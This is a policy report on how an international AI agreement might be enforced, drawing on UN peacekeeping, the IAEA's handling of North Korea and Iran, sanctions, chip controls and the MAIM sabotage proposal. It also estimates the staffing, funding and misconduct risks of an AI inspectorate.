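When a permanent member vetoes a Security Council resolution, the result is whatever happens if the Council does nothing. One permanent member can therefore prevent sanctions, which need a vote to start, and can end most peacekeeping missions, whose mandates run out unless the Council votes to renew them.

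When the mandate of UNIFIL, the UN force in southern Lebanon since 1978, came up for renewal in August 2025, US diplomats signalled that they would veto any text without a clear end date. The other Council members apparently did not want to close the mission, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026). The Council compromised on a final 16-month extension, until 31 December 2026, followed by withdrawal within a year.

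The vote was unanimous, but several members were unhappy with it, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2790 (2025), Security Council Extends Mandate* (2025). China's delegate blamed "the stubborn insistence of a permanent member", and Pakistan's pointed out that Lebanon had not asked the force to leave. They presumably voted yes because a veto would have ended the mission sooner.

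Israel and the United States argued that UNIFIL had failed to stop the armed group Hezbollah from building up its arsenal. The force's commander replied that his mandate was to support the Lebanese army, not to disarm Hezbollah. The peacekeepers also said they had helped keep the area calm for 17 years before the regional war began in 2023.

The Lebanese army was supposed to take over from the UN peacekeepers, but Israel and Hezbollah went to war again in March 2026, and Israel now occupies large parts of southern Lebanon. *UN peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (ABC News, 2026) reports that 7,500 peacekeepers will start leaving on 1 January with no plan for what comes after them. About 11,000 people remain in villages in the occupied area and depend on UN-escorted convoys to connect them to the rest of the country. *As UNIFIL winds down, Israeli presence in Lebanon complicates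 handover process* (Stracquadanio, 2026) reports that Lebanese authorities may be unable to reach some UN positions, so the handover could happen formally but not in practice.

In November all 15 Security Council members reaffirmed their support for UNIFIL. The Council's president would not comment when asked whether this meant support beyond 31 December, according to Naharnet's *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon* (2026). The Council chose that end date before the latest war, and the United States can block any change to it.

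An AI inspectorate whose mandate expired every year would give each permanent member of the Security Council an annual chance to close it by vetoing renewal. An open-ended mandate is safer. The UN's small observer mission in Kashmir has one, and it remains in place even though India has argued since 1972 that it no longer has a purpose. The UN's position is that only the Security Council can end the mission, so any permanent member could veto a decision to close it.

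### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council on 1 April. The Council imposed no sanctions. It only asked North Korea to reconsider, and China abstained from that vote.

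The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul and could have retaliated. The two governments negotiated instead. North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

The freeze lasted eight years. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the treaty in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave one day. It claimed that its 1993 notice still counted, because it had suspended that withdrawal a day before it took effect.

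The board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, and the Council again imposed no sanctions. The Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than 13 years after the board's first report. North Korea tested five more weapons by 2017, while China and Russia supported increasingly severe sanctions. But in 2022 both vetoed new sanctions, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones. The panel's mandate, like UNIFIL's, needed regular renewal, so Russia's veto was enough to close it.

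The inspectors in North Korea found the discrepancy within months of arriving. But other governments took so long to act that North Korea acquired a nuclear weapon, which made it much harder to punish. A state that gained a military advantage from a forbidden AI system might likewise become harder to punish.

### Iran

Iran was easier to punish because it had no nuclear weapons and, at first, no permanent member of the Security Council was willing to veto sanctions against it. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. In September 2005 the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and in February 2006 it referred the case to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023*.

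The Council first demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions on 23 December 2006, 322 days after the referral. In that time, a data centre with 30,000 chips could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ operations. By 2010 the Council had imposed three more rounds of sanctions, extending them to arms, shipping and banking.

Iran kept improving its ability to make nuclear material, although US officials thought the sanctions had slowed its progress. In July 2015 Iran accepted closer monitoring and limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The agreement took effect in January 2016.

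In May 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement and restored its sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. No one punished the United States for leaving. European governments set up a payment channel to protect their trade with Iran, but it handled only one transaction before they closed it. Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019. In February 2021 it stopped the additional monitoring under the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

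#### A way around the veto

The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement included a mechanism called snapback. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the UN Security Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains that any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and no member could veto their return.

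France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. The process took 30 days, compared with 322 days when the Security Council first imposed sanctions in 2006.

Snapback has limits. The United States tried to use it in 2020, but the remaining participants said it had lost the right by leaving the agreement. China and Russia also dispute the 2025 decision, and although they could not veto the sanctions, their companies and customs officials can ignore them.

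An AI treaty could include a similar rule, and the Council could adopt it in advance. The United States and China would each have to give up their veto protection only once, when they joined. It would be harder to get other countries to later sanction a state they depended on for trade or defence.

#### Bombing and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in noncompliance, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency at the end of the month.

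A second war began on 28 February 2026 and ended with a memorandum of understanding in June. US officials said the memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). On 22 June the United States announced that Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back (AFP, *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026). The next day Iran said it would not let them inspect the main bombed sites (Al-Monitor, *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

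The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was reportedly 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Iran blamed the attacks for its refusal to admit inspectors, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). UN sanctions were already back in force, so the Council had less left to threaten Iran with.

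IAEA inspectors still have no access to Iran's bombed sites. In the latest quarter they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). It has seen regular traffic at the tunnels where it believes Iran keeps highly enriched uranium. On 12 November Donald Trump said that the United States did not need a deal (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026).

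The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the inspectors lost track of the uranium. Similarly, an attack on a data centre might destroy the chips after someone had copied the model elsewhere, and the host country would probably expel the inspectors who could have looked for the copies.

### Pressure that does not need the Council

Governments can also act without the Security Council. The table compares four ways they might pressure a state that broke an AI agreement. Its judgments are inferences from the cases that follow.

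| Pressure | Whom it could reach | How quickly | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | A rival that values the other's restraint | Days to months | The agreement unravels |
| Denial of chips and equipment | Countries that import them | Months to years | Retaliation against other supplies |
| Trade penalties | Most trading states, if enough partners join in | Days to impose, often months to work | A trade war |
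| Sabotage or attack | States whose sites an attacker can find and reach | Hours to weeks | War |

#### Reciprocity

If the United States or China stops complying, the other can stop too. This is the most credible penalty between them, because neither needs anyone's permission to impose it.

Pressure from another powerful state can work without destroying the agreement. In 1983 US satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The United States kept the treaty in force but said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar came down. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989, six years after the radar was spotted, and dismantled it.

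A narrow response can also limit the damage. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding data of its own. Both governments said they would still observe the treaty's limits on warheads until it expired in February 2026. By contrast, after accusing Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and neither country had to observe its limits any longer.

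If an AI limit is meant to prevent a disaster, answering a violation with an equal one makes little sense. If China trained a dangerous model and the United States responded by training another, there would be two dangerous models. A better first response might be to suspend some data sharing or resume a less dangerous kind of training. This would work only if the violator valued what it lost, and a government that expected to win the AI race with its forbidden model might not.

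#### Chips and the machines that make them

The few countries that supply advanced chips and chip-making equipment could cut off most of the world, but they could not easily cut off the United States. Taiwan relies on American military support, and Dutch lithography machines contain American parts.

China is harder to pressure by withholding chips than most importers because it makes its own, although they are less advanced. The United States has also restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022, loosening and tightening the rules several times. It cannot threaten to cut off chips it already withholds, but it can offer to sell China more in return for compliance and stop if China breaks the agreement.

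Cutting off a country's chip supply is too slow to stop a training run already under way. A country with 300,000 suitable chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than ten days without buying another. But the effect grows over time. If its rivals doubled their computing power each year, a country that started level with them and could add none would have an eighth as much as each rival after three years. Restricting chip-making equipment takes even longer to have an effect, because factories can keep using the machines they have.

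Denial also invites retaliation. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. The next day China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States. Long restrictions also give the target a reason to build its own supply chain, so each use of this penalty may weaken the next.

#### Trade penalties

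Trade penalties can put pressure on the United States. In March 2002 it imposed tariffs on imported steel, and several trading partners complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's appeals body ruled against the United States in November 2003. The European Union was ready to impose tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including products from politically important U.S. states. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs less than a month after the ruling.

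The steel case is encouraging because the WTO only had to decide whether the United States had broken the rules, and could leave the penalty to other members. A technical inspectorate could likewise identify violations of AI safety rules and leave the penalties to a coalition of trading partners. But the dispute lasted 21 months, and Bush could back down on steel without serious harm. The United States later blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

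China and the United States can also hurt each other's economies quickly. In April 2025 they raised tariffs on each other's goods to well over 100% within days, and China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which forced some carmakers to halt production. They agreed to a truce in May. Economic pressure led both governments to negotiate, but each had also shown that it could withstand the other's measures and retaliate.

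Whether trade penalties can deter a government from cheating depends mainly on what it thinks it would gain. A country might give up a slightly better commercial AI model to keep its export markets, but it might accept a recession if its leaders believed that one more training run would bring lasting military dominance.

#### Sabotage and attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a much harsher deterrent, in which a state close to dominating others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat already exists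 because large data centres are hard to hide and protect. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities.

Sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could reach any country with a large, visible project, and a cyberattack could interrupt training faster than sanctions. But MAIM requires a state to strike first, over something its rival is building, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that sabotage would be reliable and warn that it could escalate. Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments cannot see their rivals' progress well enough, so they might miss a real threat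 or attack because of a false alarm.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 100 out of 2,000 large data centres hide a forbidden project. Intelligence agencies flag 90 of them, but also flag 10% of the 1,900 innocent sites. They would have 280 suspects, and only 32% would be guilty. If inspectors cut the false alarm rate to 1%, there would be 109 suspects, and 83% would be guilty. Inspectors would therefore make deterrence less dangerous, but an attack would probably drive them out, as it did in Iran.

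Defenders of MAIM can reply that nuclear deterrence also involved uncertainty and false alarms, and that a race without any deterrent could be worse. States have sometimes used covert sabotage without provoking immediate war. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran did not respond with military force, though it replaced the centrifuges fairly quickly. But China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so neither could safely assume that the other would treat the bombing of its data centres as a limited act.

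### Would great powers accept enforcement?

Sceptics can point to an early failure in nuclear diplomacy. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, insisted that no state should be able to veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the plan failed. Great powers have become no more willing to accept outside punishment since then, as the US position at the Council in September 2026 showed.

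Supporters of agreements can point to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each side's inspectors watched the other. No third party could have forced either country to comply, but each wanted the other's missiles gone more than it wanted to keep its own.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, because great powers have accepted inspections and kept to limits but have not let an international body coerce them. An AI agreement that relied on reciprocity would have good precedents, but there is no precedent for one that required the United States or China to submit to force.

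Both governments would still have to believe that they gained from restraint. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that both would gain. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task.) They disagree with advocates of racing, who assume that the two countries are in the game of temptation. They argue, much as *The Manhattan Trap* does, that a race is dangerous even for the winner, and add that the winner might not gain complete dominance anyway. In their view, one country's restraint can also influence whether its rival races. They accept that carefully designed deterrence might help, but they list preventive war among the dangers of a race.

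An agreement may also be useful even if it eventually fails. North Korea's plutonium freeze lasted eight years, and Iran observed the limits on its programme for about three and a half. Wasil argues that an AI agreement should aim to give researchers time to learn how to build and control advanced systems safely, not to delay those systems for ever. Nobody knows how much time they need. The Iran agreement did not survive a change of US president, and an AI agreement would have to survive several if researchers need decades.

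## Who supplies the people and the money, and why?

Rich states pay most of the bill for UN peacekeeping, and poorer states send most of the soldiers. The five permanent members of the Security Council owe about 62% of the peacekeeping budget for 2026. In early 2025 the largest troop contributors were Nepal, Rwanda, Bangladesh and India, with more than 5,000 uniformed personnel each, while the United States had a few dozen. An AI inspectorate might instead depend on the same states for both money and staff. The United States and China would probably pay the most, and they would also have most of the qualified staff and many of the data centres to inspect.

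### Who pays and who sends

The UN General Assembly revises each country's share of the peacekeeping budget every three years. It starts from the country's share of the UN's regular budget, which depends mainly on national income. The poorest countries get a 90% discount, and the permanent members of the Security Council pay the difference. Under the UN's scale for 2026, this adds almost 19% to what each permanent member would otherwise owe.

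| Country | Share of regular budget | Share of peacekeeping budget, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| China | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| Japan | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Germany | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| United Kingdom | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| France | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Russia | 2.1% | 2.5% |

The UN reimburses governments for their soldiers at one flat rate, which a UN resolution set at $1,448 per person per month from July 2022. The General Assembly agreed on an updated rate on 30 June 2026, but the UN's *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis* does not give the new figure. The UN pays separately for vehicles, weapons and other equipment that contributors bring. It says a 1.58% rise in equipment rates would cost $10.76 million, which implies total equipment payments of about $680 million a year.

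### Why governments send soldiers

Income is the most obvious motive. At $1,448 per soldier per month, 5,000 soldiers bring in about $87 million a year. That is around 0.6% of Rwanda's national income but only 0.02% of Bangladesh's, so the money could matter a great deal to Rwanda's government but very little to Bangladesh's. Individual soldiers can gain even when their government does not, since a UN tour may pay several times what they earn at home.

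*Providing Peacekeepers* (Bellamy and Williams, 2013) adds political, security, institutional and moral motives to the economic one. Brazil commanded the UN force in Haiti from 2004 to 2017 while campaigning for a permanent seat on the Security Council. Armies also gain field experience, and often foreign training and equipment. *Supplying Peace* (Bove and Elia, 2011) found that countries with cheap labour tend to supply more troops, but also linked contributions to threats to regional stability and to the number of people a war had displaced.

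Contributors' interests may affect which wars the Council discusses. Kroeker (2023), in *Where do Peacekeepers go?*, tested this for civil wars between 1990 and 2019 by checking whether troop contributors bordered the country at war or traded with it. The study concludes that the interests of states outside the Council affect where peacekeepers may eventually go.

Some governments may want to keep their armies busy abroad. Lundgren (2018), in *Backdoor Peacekeeping*, found that participation in UN peacekeeping is associated with a lower risk of coups, perhaps because officers would lose UN income if they seized power. But that income can also draw an army into politics. In January 2007, a UN official warned that the Bangladeshi army's support for a disputed election might affect its role in peacekeeping. That same day, the army pressed the president to declare a state of emergency, and the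 election did not go ahead.

### Where the profit explanation fails

Coleman and Nyblade argue in *Peacekeeping for Profit?* (2018) that observers have greatly overstated the profit motive, because even poor countries can make significant money from UN missions only under restrictive conditions. The UN's latest cost survey supports their argument. It covered ten countries that supplied 56% of the UN's organised troop and police units from 2022 to 2024: Bangladesh, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Nepal, Pakistan, Rwanda and Uruguay. The extra costs of deployment, such as allowances, kit, medical checks, transport and UN training, averaged $1,474.68 per person per month (United Nations, *Fifth Committee, 29th plenary meeting*, 2026).

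The average government therefore lost $26.68 per soldier per month at the old rate, or about $1.6 million a year on 5,000 soldiers. A country with below-average costs could still make a profit. Governments also have a reason to report high costs, because the survey helps determine the next rate.

The history of the rate is harder to reconcile with profit as the main motive. The basic payment stayed at $1,028 a month from 2002 to 2014, although the Assembly added temporary supplements towards the end. Between 2002 and 2010 the number of peacekeepers rose from about 40,000 to nearly 100,000, even though inflation was reducing the payment's value. The United Nations set the rate at $1,428 in 2018 and raised it by only $20 in 2022.

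*Buying Blue Helmets* (Boutton and D'Orazio, 2020) presents evidence that Western donors have also used foreign aid to encourage poorer states to send peacekeepers. A state whose UN reimbursements don't cover its costs may therefore still gain overall.

### Soldiers with two commanders

A government can usually get most of what it wants from peacekeeping without letting its soldiers take serious risks. A battalion of 800 earns its government about $1.16 million a month whether it patrols dangerous roads or stays near its base. But if soldiers die, the government has to explain the deaths at home. The United Nations' *8th A4P+ Progress Report* (2026) counts 13 peacekeepers killed by malicious acts in 2025, slightly more than in each of the previous two years.

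Governments reduce the risk through national caveats, which restrict what their personnel may be ordered to do. Some governments put these in writing, while others privately tell their officers to call home before carrying out a dangerous order. The mission's commander may not learn of an unwritten caveat until a unit refuses to move.

In August 2014, Syrian rebels surrounded Filipino peacekeepers on the Golan Heights. According to the Philippine military, the UN force commander told the soldiers to give up their weapons, but they consulted Manila, refused and escaped during the night. The commander disputed this account. The case shows why soldiers may trust their own government more than a UN general, and why the general cannot assume they will follow an order.

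Casualties can also lead a government to withdraw altogether. After Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers in April 1994, Belgium pulled out its contingent, which was among the best equipped in the mission. The Security Council then voted to cut the force to 270 people while the genocide was under way.

Contributors can also punish the UN for criticising them. In July 2016, government soldiers attacked aid workers in a compound about a kilometre from a UN base in Juba, South Sudan. The aid workers called for help, but no UN battalion went. After an investigation, the Secretary-General dismissed the mission's Kenyan force commander, and Kenya responded by announcing that it would withdraw its roughly 1,000 troops. The risk of losing troops may help explain why missions seldom report units that refuse orders. Contributors also often fail to prosecute their soldiers' crimes.

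The United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2026) again stresses the need for unity of command. Member states have endorsed this principle for decades, but it is hard to put into practice while governments control their soldiers' careers.

### Better troops and mixed forces

*Better Peacekeepers, Better Protection?* (Haass and Ansorg 2018) studied conflicts in Africa and Asia from 1991 to 2010. It used each contributor's military spending per soldier as a rough measure of troop quality and averaged it across each mission's troops. For example, if 80% of a mission's troops came from armies that spend $10,000 per soldier and 20% from armies that spend $100,000, the average would be $28,000. The study found that missions with higher averages protected civilians better than similarly sized missions with lower ones.

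Spending per soldier is an imperfect measure because it reflects wages as well as skill and equipment. Haass and Ansorg also suggest that countries with strong armies can put more diplomatic pressure on the warring parties, so some of the benefit may come from the governments that send the troops. Rich states may also choose missions that are more likely to succeed.

Bove and Ruggeri (2016), in *Kinds of Blue*, looked at the mix of nationalities in missions to civil wars between 1991 and 2008. A standard measure of diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen peacekeepers come from different countries:

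D = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where each s is one country's share of the force. If one country supplies 90% of the troops and another 10%, D is 0.18. If ten countries supply equal shares, it is 0.9. Bove and Ruggeri found that more diverse missions were associated with less violence against civilians.

Mixed forces can fight badly, as Howard and Dayal argue, and still protect civilians well, because protection often depends on gathering information and gaining trust. Soldiers from different countries bring different languages and skills, and they can watch one another. An AI inspectorate would need these advantages more than the ability to fight as a unit.

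### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, António Guterres ordered peacekeeping missions to cut spending by 15% and send home about a quarter of their soldiers and police. The Security Council had not reduced the missions' mandates, and the General Assembly had not cut their budgets. *The contingency plan for peacekeeping financing, explained*, from Eugene Chen's newsletter casquebleu, attributes the cuts to an expectation that the United States would pay less than half of what it owed for the year.

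The UN was used to late payments. It could borrow up to $110 million from a reserve fund, move cash between missions, or delay paying troop contributors. But if the missing money never arrives, these methods leave the UN with debts it cannot repay.

Soldiers bore most of the cuts because other costs, such as salaries and fuel, were harder to reduce. Military and police personnel accounted for 46% of mission budgets, civilian staff for 26% and operations for 28%. Over a full year, sending home a quarter of the uniformed personnel would save about 11.5% of the budget (0.25 × 46%), most of the required 15%. Guterres did not need a Council vote, because the Council sets only the maximum number of troops.

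A large funder can therefore shrink missions without using its veto. In 2025 the US administration cancelled some of the money Congress had approved, citing "mission failures", according to Security Council Report.

The cuts took little account of how dangerous each place was. The spending ceiling for the mission in South Sudan, which was sliding back towards civil war, fell by 15%, from $1,186 million to $1,008 million. The mission in quiet Cyprus lost only 8%, probably because Cyprus and Greece voluntarily pay part of its costs, so it depended less on the unpaid dues.

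#### Returning money that never arrived

A 75-year-old accounting rule made the crisis worse. The UN had to credit unspent funds to member states, even when the funds were unspent because some members had never paid them. If the Assembly approves a budget of $100 million every year and members pay only 80% of what they are billed, the UN collects and spends $80 million in the first year. It then credits the missing $20 million against the next year's bills, so it bills only $80 million and collects $64 million. In the third year it collects about $51 million.

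On 30 June 2026 the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial of a rule that returns unspent money only if the UN received it. According to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), the old rule would have cost peacekeeping about $225 million in July 2026 and another $900 million in July 2027. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that the new rule would not replace unpaid dues.

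The Assembly also approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion for 2026–27, 10% less than the year before. US diplomats welcomed it as a major restructuring, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee, 33rd plenary meeting*. Chen had warned against lowering budgets to match the reduced spending, because members would then owe less, and missions would have to cut again if the same share went unpaid.

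#### The debt in late 2026

UN members owed $3.5 billion for peacekeeping at the end of April 2026. By then the UN had paid contributing countries for their troops but still owed them $483 million for equipment. *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts unpaid peacekeeping dues at $4.1 billion in October. *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (Legis1, 2026) reports that the United States owed $2.95 billion for peacekeeping on 30 September. That is roughly 72% of the $4.1 billion.

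Some of the US debt arose because Congress capped the US share at 25% in 1994, below what the UN charges. At the current budget, the difference of about 1.15 percentage points is only $59 million a year, so the cap helps to explain the older arrears but not the recent increase.

China blames the largest contributor for the crisis, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) holds China partly responsible too. China has often paid late in the year, so missions can't use that money for expenses that come due earlier, such as fuel.

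The main penalty for not paying is weak. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country loses its vote in the General Assembly if it owes at least two full years' contributions. The United States owes $4.26 billion, and two years of its dues come to roughly $4.2 billion at current budgets. The threshold will be somewhat higher because recent budgets were larger than the current ones, but the United States is close to it. Even if it crossed the threshold, it would keep its vote and veto in the Security Council.

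### Who would work for an AI inspectorate?

The people who best understand large training runs work mainly for a few AI companies, cloud providers, chip makers, government laboratories and intelligence services. All of these employers have an interest in what inspectors find. An engineer on loan from a company may expect to return to it or own shares in it, and an intelligence officer's promotion depends on superiors at home.

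An inspectorate could borrow staff from governments and companies or hire its own. Borrowed staff would arrive with up-to-date knowledge, and their employers might keep paying them. But they could face the same divided loyalties as peacekeepers who check with their own governments before obeying an order. The Security Council's first inspection commission for Iraq relied heavily on borrowed staff. Its successor, created in December 1999, hired its inspectors as UN employees, partly because the first had become entangled with US intelligence.

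Career staff would have more reason to protect the inspectorate's reputation, but their technical knowledge would quickly go out of date. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons generally limits its staff to seven years. The limit brings in new people, but inspectors also have to think about their next employer, which in AI might be a company they are inspecting.

A sensible compromise would let career staff write the findings and bring in outside specialists for a year or two to help with technical work. The inspectorate should pay the specialists itself, require everyone to sell any shares they own in AI companies, and bar people from inspecting a recent employer. It could also cap each country's share of inspectors at 20%, which would keep the diversity measure D at 0.8 or above and limit the damage if one government withdrew its people.

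Strict rules on conflicts of interest could leave some inspectors with far more work than others. Suppose Americans make up 60% of the inspectors and 60% of the sites are in the United States. If nobody may inspect their own country, the other 40% of inspectors must handle 60% of the visits, which is more than twice as many per person as the Americans would do.

In a deal between only the United States and China, divided loyalties could be less of a problem. Each side would send its own inspectors to the other, and they would have strong reasons to look hard for violations. The difficulty would be stopping them from collecting unrelated secrets or exaggerating what they found.

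### A rough budget

This estimate for an inspectorate that monitors 300 declared data centres uses illustrative assumptions, not quotes from suppliers. Five inspectors visit each site four times a year, and each inspector spends ten working days on each visit, including travel and writing up. That comes to 60,000 inspector-days a year. If an inspector works 200 days a year, the inspectorate needs 300 inspectors. It also employs 200 engineers and analysts and 150 legal, security and administrative staff.

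| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, engineers and analysts | 500 people at $400,000 each, including benefits | $200 million |
| Other staff | 150 people at $200,000 each | $30 million |
| Travel | 1,200 visits by five people, at $8,000 per person | $48 million |
| Sensors | $1.5 million per site every five years, plus $100,000 a year for upkeep | $120 million |
| Computers for rerunning declared work | 2,000 chips at $40,000 each over four years, plus $10 million a year to run them | $30 million |
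| Satellite images, offices and secure communications | Lump sum | $40 million |
| Contingency | 15% of the above | $70 million |
| **Total** | | **$538 million** |

This is about a tenth of the UN peacekeeping budget and roughly three times what the IAEA spends on nuclear safeguards from its regular budget. The figure leaves out the cost of national intelligence work to find hidden sites.

Pay is the largest uncertainty. A cost of $400,000 per specialist allows for salaries well above those of today's nuclear inspectors but below what many leading AI engineers earn. If each specialist cost $1 million, the total would rise to about $883 million. Doubling the number of visits would raise it less, to about $731 million.

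### Where the money could come from

| Source | What it would take to raise $538 million a year | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed dues, on the UN peacekeeping scale | $141 million from the United States, $128 million from China and the rest from other members | Any large payer, for its own share |
| Voluntary contributions | Whatever donors agree to give | Donors, at any time |
| Annual fee on chips | About $27 for each of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips | Governments where the owners are based |
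| Endowment | $13.5 billion, if the inspectorate spends 4% a year | Governments able to freeze its assets |

Assessed dues spread the cost according to ability to pay, but the UN's experience shows that states do not always pay what they legally owe. If the United States withheld its share, the travel costs saved by cancelling every inspection visit would cover only a third of the shortfall, so the inspectorate would also have to dismiss staff. Voluntary funding would give donors even more control, because they could pay for inspections of a rival and decline to pay for inspections of themselves.

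A chip fee would be small compared with the price of a chip, which can be tens of thousands of dollars. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills are a partial precedent. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into them directly, so governments do not have to approve the money every year. An AI inspectorate could collect its fee when it issued or renewed a chip's permit. But a government could forbid its companies to pay. The inspectorate's income would also grow with the number of chips, which might make it reluctant to support limits on building more.

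An endowment would best protect the inspectorate from annual budget disputes. But raising $13.5 billion would be hard, since that is more than two and a half years of UN peacekeeping budgets. Members would also lose a way to discipline the inspectorate if it wasted money.

A chip fee and a reserve would be more realistic. A reserve equal to one year's budget could replace the US share for nearly four years if other funding continued. Members would have to pay into it before inspections began, while the governments that most wanted the treaty were still willing to fund it.

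## What misconduct have peacekeepers and inspectors committed, and what has reduced it?

Some peacekeepers have sexually exploited or abused people under their protection. In 2010 peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, starting an epidemic that killed almost 10,000 people. In the 1990s the United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying. This is the closest precedent for the misconduct AI inspectors might commit. The UN has introduced many reforms, but there is little good evidence on which work. The most encouraging finding is that missions receive fewer allegations of sexual abuse when more of their personnel are women or come from countries with greater gender equality.

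### Counting sexual exploitation and abuse

Since 2003, UN rules have defined sexual exploitation as taking advantage of someone's vulnerability, or of one's own power over them, for sexual purposes. They define sexual abuse as a physical sexual act, or the threat of one, by force or under unequal or coercive conditions. The rules forbid sex with anyone under 18 and exchanging money, food or favours for sex.

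UN peacekeeping and political missions recorded 51 allegations of sexual exploitation and abuse in 2025, the fewest since 2007, according to the United Nations' *Special measures for protection from sexual exploitation and abuse* (2026). Soldiers accounted for 26 of them, civilians for 17, and police and other government-provided personnel for 8. In 2024, there were more than 100 allegations, according to WBHM's *Sexual misconduct allegations in UN missions topped 100 in 2024*.

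| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations in all missions | 102 | 51 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 44 | 24 |
| Central African Republic | 40 | 20 |
| Victims identified | 125 | 57 |
| Children among them | 27 | 13 |

Troop cuts explain little of this decline, because the UN had almost as many uniformed personnel in September 2025 as in December 2024. Prevention may have improved, but aid cuts have also closed local organisations that receive most complaints, and reports reaching UN investigators from the Congo fell by more than 70%. The UN advises looking at trends over many years before drawing conclusions.

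Many victims never complain. They may fear retaliation or shame, depend on the abuser's money, or not know that he has broken a rule. In a study of transactional sex between peacekeepers and Haitians, few of the people interviewed knew the UN mission's policies, according to GSDRC's *It's not a gift when it comes with price*. Complaints can also come years after the abuse. In 2024, 65 of the 102 allegations involved women who had given birth and wanted child support.

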